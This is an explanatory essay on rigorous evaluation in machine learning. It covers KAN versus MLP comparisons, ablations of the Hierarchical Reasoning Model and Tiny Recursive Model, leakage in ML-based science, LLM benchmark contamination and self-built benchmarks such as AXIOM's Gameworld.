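Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) are a useful case because their inventors claimed better accuracy and interpretability, and many other researchers then tested them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed them in *KAN* as an alternative to MLPs, which are also a component of every transformer. In an MLP, each connection between two nodes multiplies a signal by a number, and each node adds up what it receives and passes the sum through a fixed curve. In a KAN, each connection applies its own learned curve to the signal, and the nodes only add.

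The idea comes from the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, which dates from the 1950s. In symbols, any continuous function of *n* variables, each within a limited range, has the form

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_q Φ_q( Σ_p φ_qp(x_p) )

where *p* runs from 1 to *n*, *q* runs from 1 to 2*n* + 1, and every φ and Φ is a function of one variable. Addition is the only step that combines variables. Division of positive numbers shows how this is possible, because x/y = exp(log x − log y). A KAN that Liu and colleagues trained on examples of division learned exactly these curves, two logarithms and an exponential.

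The curves in the theorem may be so jagged that no network could learn them, and researchers long considered the theorem useless for machine learning. Liu and colleagues used more layers than the theorem does and built each curve as a spline, a smooth line of polynomial pieces joined end to end. They proved that if a function can be written with smooth curves in this way, the error of a suitable KAN with *G* pieces per curve is at most proportional to 1/*G*⁴ for cubic splines. Doubling the number of pieces therefore cuts this limit by a factor of 16, however many variables the function has. But they leave open whether tasks such as language have smooth representations, and whether training would find them.

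### The original claims

Liu and colleagues claimed that KANs were more accurate and interpretable than MLPs "on small-scale AI + Science tasks", a limit that many later enthusiasts ignored. On 15 special functions from mathematics and physics, KANs were more accurate than MLPs with the same number of parameters. On a set of textbook physics equations, the two did about equally well. On one differential equation, a KAN was 100 times as accurate as an MLP with 100 times as many parameters, but Liu and colleagues warned that this comparison might be unfair to MLPs because the solution was a simple formula. They also reported that KANs usually took 10 times as long to train, which they regarded as an engineering problem.

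Liu and colleagues' best-known KAN result has a weak baseline. The task was to predict a property of mathematical knots from 17 others. DeepMind had done this earlier with an MLP of about 300,000 parameters that was 78.0 percent accurate. A KAN with about 200 parameters reached 81.6 percent. Soon afterwards, a laboratory at Georgia Tech reached 80 percent with an MLP of only 60 parameters, and Liu and colleagues added this to their paper. DeepMind's network was never meant to be small, so the comparison showed that the problem was easy, not that KANs were a thousand times more efficient.

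### Matched comparisons of KANs and MLPs

Yu, Yu and Wang (2024), in *KAN or MLP*, ran the first broad matched comparison. They trained KANs and MLPs of many sizes and compared them separately at equal parameter counts and at equal compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs, single steps of arithmetic).

| Tasks | Matched on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 mathematical formulas | Parameters | KAN better on 7 |
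| The same 8 formulas | Compute | KAN better on 2, MLP on 1, the rest about equal |
| 8 general machine-learning datasets | Either | MLP better on 6, KAN on 1, 1 about equal |
| 8 image datasets | Either | MLP better on all 8 |
| 2 audio datasets | Either | MLP better on both |

Yu and colleagues then gave an MLP spline activation functions in place of its fixed ones. It matched or beat the KAN on every formula, so the KAN's advantage came from its splines and did not require the rest of its design. Liu and colleagues had found, on a toy problem that they called extremely simple, that KANs keep old skills while learning new ones. That result did not hold when Yu and colleagues taught both networks to recognize handwritten digits in three batches. Afterwards, the KANs got every digit from the first two batches wrong, whereas an MLP of the same size still got 74 percent of the first batch and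 65 percent of the second right.

Yu and colleagues scored each network by its best result on the test data at any point in training, which inflates the scores of both KANs and MLPs. However, they searched over more options for the KANs than for the MLPs, such as the number and degree of the spline pieces, so too few tuning trials are unlikely to explain why the KANs did worse.

A second comparison, *A Benchmarking Study of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks on Tabular Data* (Poeta, Giobergia and colleagues, 2024), favored KANs. It compared KANs with MLPs that had the same number of parameters on nine tabular datasets, and KANs were more accurate on eight. Several of these wins mean little. On one dataset, the KAN scored 92.80 percent and the MLP 92.75, a smaller difference than KANs showed from run to run. On another, where the task is to classify poker hands, the KAN scored 99.9 percent and the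 MLP 92.4, a gap unlikely to be noise. But all the networks trained for only ten passes through the data, with a single learning rate schedule. If that schedule suited KANs better, the gap would be a result of tuning. The study also left out methods based on decision trees, although it notes that these usually beat neural networks on tabular data. Someone who wants to classify such data should compare KANs with those methods first.

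### How readable a KAN is

Each connection in a KAN is a curve that a person can plot and inspect. Liu and colleagues train the network with a penalty that favors few active connections, remove the inactive ones, replace each remaining curve with a familiar function such as a sine or a square, and print the resulting formula. On data generated from exp(sin(πx) + y²), this procedure recovers the formula exactly. The curves also explain the network faithfully, at least before anyone replaces them, because they are the functions the network uses to compute its output.

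Extracting a formula from a KAN works less well on problems whose answer isn't known to be simple. For the knots, mathematicians working with DeepMind had found a short formula that is right 83.1 percent of the time. The KAN's most accurate formula, at 84.0 percent, is a long nest of sines, tangents and exponentials. Liu and colleagues got a similarly short formula only after assuming that the answer was a ratio of two polynomials. In a physics problem, the automatic formula classified 97.1 percent of cases correctly but looked nothing like the true law, which is a few symbols long. A user could get closer by guessing which functions belonged where. Liu and colleagues present this kind of collaboration as a strength, and for a physicist with good intuitions it may be one. They concede that when a KAN was used to look for relations among the knot properties without a set target, it found only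 relations that were already known.

Size is the greater obstacle to interpreting KANs. *A preliminary study on continual learning in computer vision using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) describes a KAN for handwritten digits with 784 inputs, 128 hidden nodes and 10 outputs. It has 101,632 curves, too many for anyone to understand by looking at them. The evidence supports the interpretability claim for networks with perhaps a few dozen curves, which is roughly what Liu and colleagues claimed, but it gives no reason to expect that a language model made of KANs would be readable.

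### Where KANs still have an advantage

KANs remain most promising for scientific equations. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (Noorizadegan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists 26 comparisons on differential equations. KAN variants were more accurate in 21, about equal in four, and better or equal in one, depending on the problem. Many variants replace splines with other curves, and the best choice varies by equation.

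All 26 compare KANs with plain MLPs or plain physics-informed networks (MLPs trained to satisfy an equation), although better versions of both exist. An engineer would also want to know whether a KAN beats a conventional numerical solver, and McGreivy and Hakim found that researchers often compare new methods with weak versions of these solvers. Noorizadegan and colleagues describe their list as tendencies and say that studies that emphasize fair comparison often contradict one another. A reasonable reading is that KANs are a useful option for fitting smooth formulas and solving some equations, but that nobody has shown them to be a better general-purpose network.

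### What to match

The results for the eight formulas show that the comparison depends heavily on what the researchers hold equal. A KAN uses several parameters to describe each curve, where an MLP uses one per connection, and evaluating the curve takes far more arithmetic. Matching parameter counts therefore hides the extra arithmetic. The digit-reading KAN has about 813,000 parameters and needs 52.9 million FLOPs per image, about 32 times the 1.63 million that an MLP with about as many parameters needs.

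Matching compute is a separate problem because the amount of computation depends on the hardware. At any point on a cubic spline, only four of the terms that define the curve are nonzero. Graphics chips generally calculate all the terms because they are fastest at large uniform operations, but a specially designed chip could skip the zeros. Khalid, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Oriented Inference Complexity of Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, point out that the usual formula's count of 1,563 FLOPs for one finely divided curve greatly overstates the computation needed on such a chip. An MLP might therefore outperform a KAN at equal compute on a graphics chip but not on special hardware.

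Users notice wall-clock time, but it depends partly on the quality of the code. *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026) compared KANs and MLPs on 12 datasets. The KANs always took more than 30 seconds to train, while the MLPs rarely took more than five. Poeta and colleagues used a more efficient KAN program and found a difference of only about 1.5 to 2.5 times. The methods being compared should also have equal data, which they did not in Logical Intelligence's sudoku test.

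An equal tuning budget can mean equal time or an equal number of trials, and neither choice is neutral. If one KAN trial takes as long as ten MLP trials, equal time gives the KAN 10 trials for the MLP's 100, which alone would lower the KAN's score by about 2 points in the invented example. Equal trials would give the KAN ten times as much compute. The best practice is to plot each method's score against both the number of trials and total compute, so that readers can see whether the curves cross. Someone building a phone app may care most about memory, while a laboratory that trains one huge model cares about compute. If a new method wins on only one measure, its inventors should name that measure in the claim.

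### The advantage of a mature baseline

Inventors of new methods can fairly object that these comparisons favor established ones. Thousands of people have improved MLPs and transformers over many years, and their discoveries are built into the default settings, the software and the chips. Giving each method a hundred tuning trials does not make up for that. By this argument, a promising idea will lose most matched comparisons in its first few years.

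*Efficiency Bottlenecks of Convolutional Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Dahal, Murad and Rahimi, 2025) compares AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, with a KAN version trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs. The KAN version did far worse. But the original AlexNet was a finished model downloaded from a standard software library, and others had already worked out its training recipe, while the KAN had no established recipe. Dahal and colleagues estimated that even a modest search of 24 settings would have taken about 1,150 GPU-days. Their result is good evidence against using such a network today, but much weaker evidence that the idea can never work.

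The complaint has limits, though, because many improvements are not tied to one architecture. The techniques that made the LSTM competitive again in 2017 came partly from work on other networks, and researchers can usually apply them to a new method. They can also compare bare versions of both methods, then add the same improvements to each to see which gains more. The complaint also weakens with time. KANs have had more than two years of attention and dozens of variants, so when a KAN still loses to a plain MLP on images, its newness is a less convincing explanation than it was in 2024.

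How much the complaint matters depends on the decision being made. A bank choosing a fraud detector should compare the new method with the best mature system it can buy, even if that is unfair to the inventors. A funder deciding whether to support five more years of research can accept that the new method performs worse today, provided that the gap has been closing as people work on it. But anyone who claims that the method will win once it has had the same attention should present that as a forecast, not a result.

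## Ablation studies: which part of the system produces the result

Even a perfectly matched comparison shows only that one whole system beats another. New systems usually differ from old ones in several ways, and inventors tend to credit the difference that interests them most. An ablation tests whether that difference deserves the credit, usually by retraining the system with the part removed or replaced and comparing the scores. If the score hardly changes, the part was not contributing much.

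A score can be real and reproducible without supporting the principle credited for it. Suppose a system scores 40 percent with its new principle and 39 percent without it. We would expect a score of about 40 whether or not the principle was any good, so the score's likelihood ratio for the claim that the principle caused it is close to 1. Running the full system a hundred more times would confirm the score but wouldn't change that ratio.

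The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a small puzzle-solving network from 2025, is an unusually well-documented case, because several groups took it apart.

### The ARC-AGI benchmark

HRM became famous for its score on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. Each task has two or three demonstrations, pairs of colored grids in which the second grid follows from the first by a rule, such as "recolor the largest shape". The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts to get every cell right.

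ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, describes three sets of tasks in its August 2025 analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. Developers build their systems on a public training set and check them on a public evaluation set, each with 400 tasks in the first version, ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize keeps the third set offline to verify claims, and calls it semi-private because testing a commercial model means sending the tasks to the company that runs the model. A harder version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, appeared in 2025.

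### How HRM works

In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), Wang, Li and colleagues reported that their model, HRM, solved 40.3 percent of the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1. HRM has only 27 million parameters and learned from about 1,000 tasks, yet it beat OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini-high, which scored 34.5 percent. Wang and colleagues attributed the result to HRM's design, which is modeled on how slow brain regions guide fast ones.

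HRM has a slow module for planning and a fast module for details. Both are small transformers, and each keeps a list of numbers as its working notes. They update these notes as follows:

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x)  (fast module, several times)

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)  (slow module, once)

Here *x* is the puzzle, z_L is the fast module's hidden state, and z_H is the slow module's. In one pass, HRM runs a few such cycles and then decodes an answer from z_H.

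An outer loop then feeds both sets of notes back in for another pass, up to 16 times, so that HRM can revise its answer. During training, the program compares the answer with the correct one and adjusts the parameters after every pass. HRM also learns when to stop working on a training puzzle and move on to the next.

When HRM solves a test grid, it receives only the grid and a puzzle identifier, which is a code for the task. It doesn't receive the task's demonstrations, so it has to learn during training which rule goes with which identifier. The researchers also use data augmentation, rotating, flipping and recoloring each task to produce up to 1,000 variants. HRM solves all the variants of a test grid, the program reverses the changes, and the two most common answers become the two attempts.

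To support the brain analogy, Wang and colleagues measured how many dimensions each module's activity spreads over. The slow module used about 90 and the fast module about 30, a ratio of 3, compared with about 2.25 between high and low areas of the mouse cortex. An untrained HRM showed no such difference. They acknowledged that this evidence was "correlational". The closest they came to an ablation was a comparison with a plain transformer, which scored about 21 percent. HRM scored nearly twice that, but it differed from the transformer in both the hierarchy and the adaptive loop, so the comparison could not show which of the two was responsible.

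### ARC Prize's experiments

ARC Prize first ran HRM on 100 semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, where it scored 32 percent, down from 41 percent on the public tasks. The drop was on the large side, but the two sets are not equally difficult, and chance alone can move a score on 100 tasks by about 9 points in either direction. A model that had merely overfitted the public tasks might have fallen to 10 percent or less. The ARC-AGI-1 result was genuine, and ARC Prize called it impressive for such a small model. On ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored only 2 percent.

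The foundation then changed one component at a time and measured the score on the public evaluation set:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Replace the two modules with a plain transformer of equal size | Score stays within about 5 points |
| Allow two passes in training instead of one | Gain of 13 points |
| Allow eight passes instead of one | Score doubles |
| Train only on the evaluation tasks' demonstrations | 31 percent instead of 41 |
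| Use 300 variants of each task instead of 1,000 | Almost no loss |

The plain transformer did nearly as well without any tuning, as long as it had the same outer loop, identifiers and augmentation. With a single pass, the two performed equally well.

Most of the loop's benefit comes during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes but allowed only one at test time beat a model trained with one pass by more than 15 points. Both use the same amount of computation on a test puzzle, so the difference must come from what they learned.

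Experiments on sudoku also suggest that HRM does not need its hierarchy. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) removed the slow module and doubled the number of layers in the fast one. Accuracy was similar or slightly better, and the run took 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) found that a looped transformer with a single set of notes solved slightly more puzzles than HRM.

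### Training on the evaluation tasks

ARC Prize did not count HRM's training on the evaluation tasks as leakage, because HRM trained only on the demonstrations and never on the answers to the test grids. The demonstrations are part of the question, and every solver, human or machine, is supposed to learn from them.

Without the other 560 training tasks, HRM kept about three quarters of its score, so most of its success came from fitting the tasks on which it was tested. ARC Prize compares this with CompressARC, a system that trains a new, tiny network on each puzzle and scores about 20 percent. HRM could still transfer some skill among the 400 evaluation tasks. ARC Prize guessed that training on each task separately would lower HRM's score to CompressARC's level, but did not have time to check.

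HRM therefore cannot solve a task whose identifier was missing from its training. An LLM can read new demonstrations in its prompt, whereas HRM needs another training run, which is partly why the 100 semi-private tasks took more than nine hours. The score is good evidence that a small network can extract rules from a few examples by training on them, but weak evidence of a reasoning ability that carries over to new problems. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar limit on sudoku, where an HRM trained on ordinary 9×9 grids solved 63.5 percent of new 9×9 puzzles and none of the much easier 4×4 ones.

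### The Tiny Recursive Model

If the hierarchy adds little, a simpler system should do as well. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduces the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which replaces HRM's two networks with a single two-layer network. With 7 million parameters, TRM scored 44.6 percent on ARC-AGI-1. On Sudoku-Extreme, which HRM's inventors compiled, TRM scored 87.4 percent and HRM scored 55.0 percent.

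Jolicoeur-Martineau also published the ablation table that the HRM paper lacked. On Sudoku-Extreme, restoring two separate networks lowered TRM's accuracy to 82.4 percent. Restoring HRM's training shortcut, which calculates adjustments from only the last step of each module, lowered it to 56.5 percent. Wang and colleagues had recommended this shortcut partly because it was more biologically plausible than the usual method.

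Ablation did support one part of HRM's design, the use of two internal states. TRM also keeps two, and its accuracy fell to 71.9 percent with only one. In Jolicoeur-Martineau's explanation, which involves no hierarchy, one state holds the current answer and the other holds the working, so a model with a single state has to store both in it.

*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) measured how much TRM depends on the identifiers and voting it inherited from HRM. A publicly released TRM scored 40 percent with voting over 1,000 variants and 29.25 percent with a single attempt at the original grid. With a blank or wrong identifier it scored zero, which shows that the rule is stored in what the model learned about each identifier. Without the right identifier, the model is like a person who sees the test grid but not the demonstrations, and who would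 not know the rule either. The paper also found that TRM reached 38.25 percent after its first recursion step and gained only about 2 points from the rest, which fits ARC Prize's finding that the loop matters mostly in training.

By the end of 2025, the brain-inspired explanation of HRM had lost most of its support, but the interest in HRM was justified. In December, ARC Prize (2025) named 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop" and gave its first prize for papers to Jolicoeur-Martineau. The winning entry in its ARC-AGI-2 competition, which scored 24 percent, included components based on TRM. HRM contained a useful technique, which readers could have missed by dismissing the system for its doubtful neuroscience, or by taking its real score as support for that neuroscience and copying the brain-inspired parts.

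### Reasoning or guessing

Knowing that the loop helps does not explain what it does. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) found that on a single sudoku puzzle, HRM typically makes no progress for many passes and then gets everything right almost at once. Improvement looks smooth only when averaged over thousands of puzzles, because the jumps happen at different passes.

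HRM can also get stuck on a wrong grid. It sometimes fails on a puzzle with one blank cell, because it trained only on very hard puzzles and never learned to leave a nearly finished grid alone. Ren and Liu conclude that HRM is closer to guessing than to reasoning.

The paper's best evidence comes from relabeling. Swapping all the 3s and 7s in a sudoku leaves the logic unchanged, so a solver that follows the logic should succeed on both versions or neither. HRM often solves one and fails the other. Voting over nine relabeled versions raised its accuracy from 55.0 to 73.2 percent. Also adding easier puzzles to the training data and pooling ten snapshots of the model taken during training raised it further, to 96.9 percent.

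"Guessing" is still a somewhat unfair word, because random guesses would practically never solve a hard sudoku and HRM solves more than half of them in one run. Rodrigues and Kang instead describe HRM as gradually refining a solution while taking the constraints into account, but the curves they rely on are averages over many puzzles, which could hide sudden jumps. Ren and Liu do establish that HRM lacks a reliable method and that extra attempts make up for much of this. Their findings count against the hope that the slow module would provide a readable plan.

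### Interacting parts

An ablation measures what a part adds to the particular system around it. In Ren and Liu's results, adding easier puzzles to the training data gained 4.9 points on its own, but 11.5 points when the other two improvements were already in place.

The newer model from HRM's inventors raises the same issue. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the slow and fast modules to language and compared the result with a transformer with the same number of parameters (one billion) and the same training compute. They also changed the training in two ways. The model learned to predict only the answers to questions instead of all the text, and each word in a question could draw on later words in the question as well as earlier ones. The scores below are for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

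| Training | Transformer | HRM-Text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.6 | 43.7 | 3.1 |
| Answers only | 47.7 | 50.6 | 2.9 |
| Answers only, with two-way reading of the question | 53.2 | 60.7 | 7.6 |

All the changes together gained about 20 points. If the architecture is added first, it gets credit for 3 of them and the training for 17. If it is added last, it gets nearly 8 and the training between 12 and 13. Neither order is more correct, and a claimant who reports only one can choose the more flattering order. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, whether the architecture helps depends on the training. HRM-Text was 16 points ahead with ordinary training, 9 behind with answers only, and 3 ahead with both changes.

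HRM-Text comes closest to a reply to the critics. On MMLU, it scored at least 4 points higher than every alternative with about the same training compute, including looped transformers and a transformer with three times as many parameters. A version of TRM with a billion parameters was unstable in training. The two-speed design may therefore help language models, even though it helped little on puzzles. But HRM-Text drops adaptive halting and adds new stabilizing techniques, so its success does not show that the hierarchy produced the 2025 ARC-AGI score.

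An ablation can also make a useful part look useless if another part does the same job, because removing either one alone doesn't lower performance. Such redundancy is an unlikely explanation for the HRM results. HRM's modules and outer loop both repeat a computation, so if they were redundant, the modules should have helped most when the outer loop made only one pass. ARC Prize found that with one pass, the modules did no better than a plain transformer.

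### Unfair replacements

Differences in compute and tuning can distort an ablation, as they can any comparison. ARC Prize matched its transformer to HRM in parameter count, but HRM uses more compute because it runs its modules several times per pass. ARC Prize also did not tune the transformer separately. Both differences favor HRM, so the hierarchy probably contributes less than 5 points.

More often, poor tuning exaggerates the importance of whatever the researchers removed. A finished system's settings suit the parts it has, so almost any change will lower the score until someone adjusts them. When Jolicoeur-Martineau put HRM's training shortcut into TRM, the number of recursions stayed at the value that suited TRM without it, so the 31-point drop may overstate the shortcut's effect. But poor tuning probably doesn't explain most of the drop, because HRM, which uses the shortcut, scored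 no higher than 62.3 percent at any of the seven recursion settings that Jolicoeur-Martineau tried.

Results from one task may not hold on another, either. In TRM, Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced attention with a simpler component:

| TRM version | Sudoku-Extreme | Mazes | ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With attention | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% |
| Without attention | 87.4% | 0.0% | 29.6% |

Attention would appear harmful if tested only on sudoku and necessary if tested only on mazes.

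### Switching off a part of a finished model

Some researchers skip the retraining and disable a part of a model that has already learned to use it. This takes much less compute, but it measures only how far the finished model relies on the part. The model may fail without the part even though it could have learned to do the task without it.

Rodrigues and Kang ablated HRM's slow module by setting its state to zero at every pass, and the share of sudoku cells HRM got right fell by 19.3 points. This drop is weaker evidence for the hierarchy than it looks on its own, because a transformer that never had a slow module does just as well by learning to keep its draft solution elsewhere.

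Experiments on trained models are more useful for learning what a part does. In sudoku, the slow module's notes hold the developing solution, but in mazes, Rodrigues and Kang found the intermediate route mainly in the fast module's notes. When they replaced those notes with notes from a different maze, the share of valid paths fell by 43 to 56 percentage points from the fifth pass onward, while replacing the slow module's notes had little effect until the final pass. "Slow" and "fast" describe how often each module runs, but which one holds the plan depends on the puzzle.

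## Test data: leakage, contamination and benchmarks built by the claimant

Comparisons and ablations rely on test scores, which are supposed to predict how a system will do on new cases. Leakage inflates these scores, and a test can also mislead if the developers picked one that happens to suit their design.

### Leakage in scientific research

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 papers that document leakage in 17 scientific fields. Together, the errors affect 294 studies. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types:

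| Type of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| No test set | Researchers score a model on the same records it learned from |
| Joint preprocessing | They fill gaps in the data using training and test records together |
| Joint feature selection | They use all the records to decide which variables to include |
| Duplicates | The same record appears in both the training and the test data |
| Illegitimate feature | A model predicts high blood pressure from prescriptions for blood-pressure drugs |
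| Temporal leakage | A model learns from 2015 data and then "forecasts" 2010 |
| Non-independence | Training and test images come from the same patients, but the claim is about new patients |
| Sampling bias | A study of autism diagnosis leaves out borderline cases, which are often the hardest |

Joint feature selection, which chooses variables using the training and test records together, can inflate test accuracy even though the model never trains on the test records. Suppose a dataset has 100 patients, half of them ill, and 1,000 yes-or-no variables set by coin flips. The variable that best predicts the illness will match it in about 66 patients. If researchers pick that variable before splitting the patients into training and test groups, it will be right for about 66 percent of the test group but only half of new patients.

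Kapoor and Narayanan also reran studies that predict civil wars. Of the 12 papers with complete code and data, four claimed that complex machine-learning models outperform logistic regression, a decades-old method that adds up weighted factors. Only those four contained leakage. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared in three of them and shrank in the fourth from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random case of war above a random case of peace.

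Leakage had also helped the simple models, but it helped the complex ones more because they can pick up more kinds of accidental pattern. An error that affects both sides of a comparison therefore doesn't necessarily cancel out, and may favor the newer, more flexible method.

Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a running list by the same two researchers, had grown to 648 affected papers in 30 fields by May 2024. One review of legal research found problems in 156 of 171 papers. These totals are weak evidence of how common leakage is in science as a whole, because they come from people who went looking for errors. They are also minimums, since most reviewers read the papers but not the code.

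### Contamination of language-model benchmarks

Contamination occurs when questions from a public benchmark end up in an LLM's training data. Outsiders can rarely check for it directly because most companies keep their training data secret.

One indirect way to detect contamination is to write a new test in the style of an old one. GSM8k is a public set of school arithmetic problems. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 similar problems, called GSM1k, without LLM help. They matched the two sets on the number of steps and the size of the answers. Other people who tried to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. A model that did worse on GSM1k than on GSM8k had probably seen GSM8k.

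Some models' accuracy fell by as much as 8 percent, but that of the leading models of 2024 hardly fell. Phi-2, a small model whose accuracy dropped by 6 percent, still solved more than half of the new problems, so contamination accounted for only part of its apparent ability.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) suggests that contamination is now severe in some models. It tests base models, which developers have not yet turned into assistants. Each model gets a few solved examples and a test question, and can keep writing after it answers. Some models go on to write out other questions from the same test, with the official answers. One reproduced the original's misspelling "examble". The table gives the share of two tests that each model recited, and its average score on 20 benchmarks before and after the researchers marked every recited question as wrong.

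| Base model | HumanEval (programming) recited | OpenBookQA (science) recited | Average score | Adjusted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 0% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 0% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.4% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last, but the adjustment is harsh because it assumes that the model could not have answered any recited question without having seen it. In a milder comparison using the published figures, ERNIE was right on about 92 percent of the GSM8k questions it recited and about 86 percent of those it didn't. On OpenBookQA, it was right on 97 percent of the unrecited questions. It may have seen the unrecited questions in training too, without reciting them exactly. Recitation is therefore excellent evidence that a model has seen a test, but it can't show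 how much that raised the model's score.

Fresh questions give a better estimate, but they can miss contamination from training items that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the public training data of the LLM Olmo 3 for such items. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic programming tasks, and for 76 percent of the contest problems in CodeForces. No standard filter removed more than 6.5 percent of these duplicates.

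Such duplicates make up only about 4 in 10,000 training items. But when Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on a mixture with that proportion, accuracy on MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories, rose by 10 to 11 points. Accuracy also rose on MuSR questions with no duplicate in the mixture, but in most of their experiments, scores on related benchmarks did not improve. A new test in the same style as MuSR would therefore give similarly inflated scores, so a test in a different style is needed to detect that the skill is narrow.

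Contamination also affects coding agents. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compares scores on 89 programming tasks with scores on slightly altered versions of them. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8 percent on the originals and 68.0 percent on the altered versions. The altered tasks may be harder, so the drop alone is weak evidence of contamination. Stronger evidence comes from another benchmark, where an automatic judge found that on 9 of 63 tasks the same model stated rules from the hidden grading tests that its instructions didn't mention. The previous version, Kimi K3, did this on one task.

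Contamination can favor either the new system or the baseline. If the new system learns from scratch, as HRM did, and the baseline is an LLM, contamination raises the baseline's score and may hide a real advantage. If the new system contains an LLM, contamination may raise its score instead.

### Reusing a test set

A test can become less reliable even if no model ever trains on it. Suppose developers build 100 versions of a system, each with a true accuracy of 80 percent, and publish the one that scores highest on a test of 1,000 questions. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, and the best of 100 scores is typically 2.5 standard deviations above the average. The published score will be about 83 percent, but the system will still average 80 percent on new questions. With 10,000 questions, the inflation would be only about 1 point. It would also be smaller if the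 versions tended to fail on the same questions, as real ones often do, because their scores would then differ less by chance.

Computer-vision researchers had used the same test images for years, so some of their apparent progress could have come from fitting those images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, repeating the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the classifiers stayed in almost the same order. Each point of improvement on the old ImageNet test corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one, whereas if developers had merely been fitting the old test, the highest scorers should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that the progress was real.

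Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They trained 36,000 models and chose settings both properly, on separate validation data, and improperly, on the test data. Tuning on the test data added only 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, partly because both procedures chose the same settings in nearly half of the runs. It added 1.0 to 1.6 points on MRPC, a small test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. The rankings barely changed on any benchmark.

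But the rankings survived because every model was tuned on the test set. If only one model had been, the average gain on MRPC would have lifted five of the seven lower-ranked models past the next one up. On CIFAR-10, it would have lifted only one. Fregonara and colleagues warn against mixing scores from models tuned on the test set with scores from models that weren't. They studied single searches of 30 random settings, so their results don't cover hundreds of laboratories reusing one test for a decade.

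Even proper tuning can select settings that have the best validation score but do worse on unseen data than settings the search had preferred earlier. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalyzed tuning runs from seven large studies to look for this problem. Among the runs in which tuning had achieved a measurable gain at some point, about 60 percent did not have it, but about 10 percent finished with settings that were worse than the ones they started from.

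This doesn't contradict the reassuring results about rankings, because overtuning doesn't inflate scores on properly held-out test data. It does leave developers with a worse system than they could have had. Schneider and colleagues consider it a particular concern with small datasets, where validation scores are noisy. A hundred tuning trials may therefore be generous for a baseline with a million images but harmful for one with a few hundred medical records.

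### AXIOM and the Gameworld benchmark

Claimants can also get a flattering result without leakage by designing the benchmark themselves. One example is AXIOM, an agent from the company Verses that learns to play simple video games.

AXIOM uses active inference, a theory from neuroscience about how living things perceive and act. An active-inference agent keeps a model of its surroundings in the form of probabilities and revises it after every observation. To choose what to do, it imagines the results of several plans and picks the one with the highest value of

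expected reward + expected information

The second term acts like curiosity. The agent may try something unrewarding because the result would improve its model.

*AXIOM* (2025) describes an agent made of four parts, none of which is a neural network. The first divides each frame into objects, each with a position, a color and a shape. The second sorts the objects into types. The third describes movement as a series of simple motions such as falling or bouncing. The fourth predicts the next motion and reward from the player's action and the nearest other object. When an observation doesn't fit any existing component, the agent adds a new one. Every 500 frames, it checks for components to merge.

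Verses tested AXIOM on Gameworld, a set of ten games it created for the purpose with help from an LLM. Each agent got 10,000 steps (single actions) per game. The baselines were DreamerV3, which also learns a model of its world, and BBF, which learns directly which actions lead to reward. The table gives the average total reward over ten runs.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 |
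| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 |

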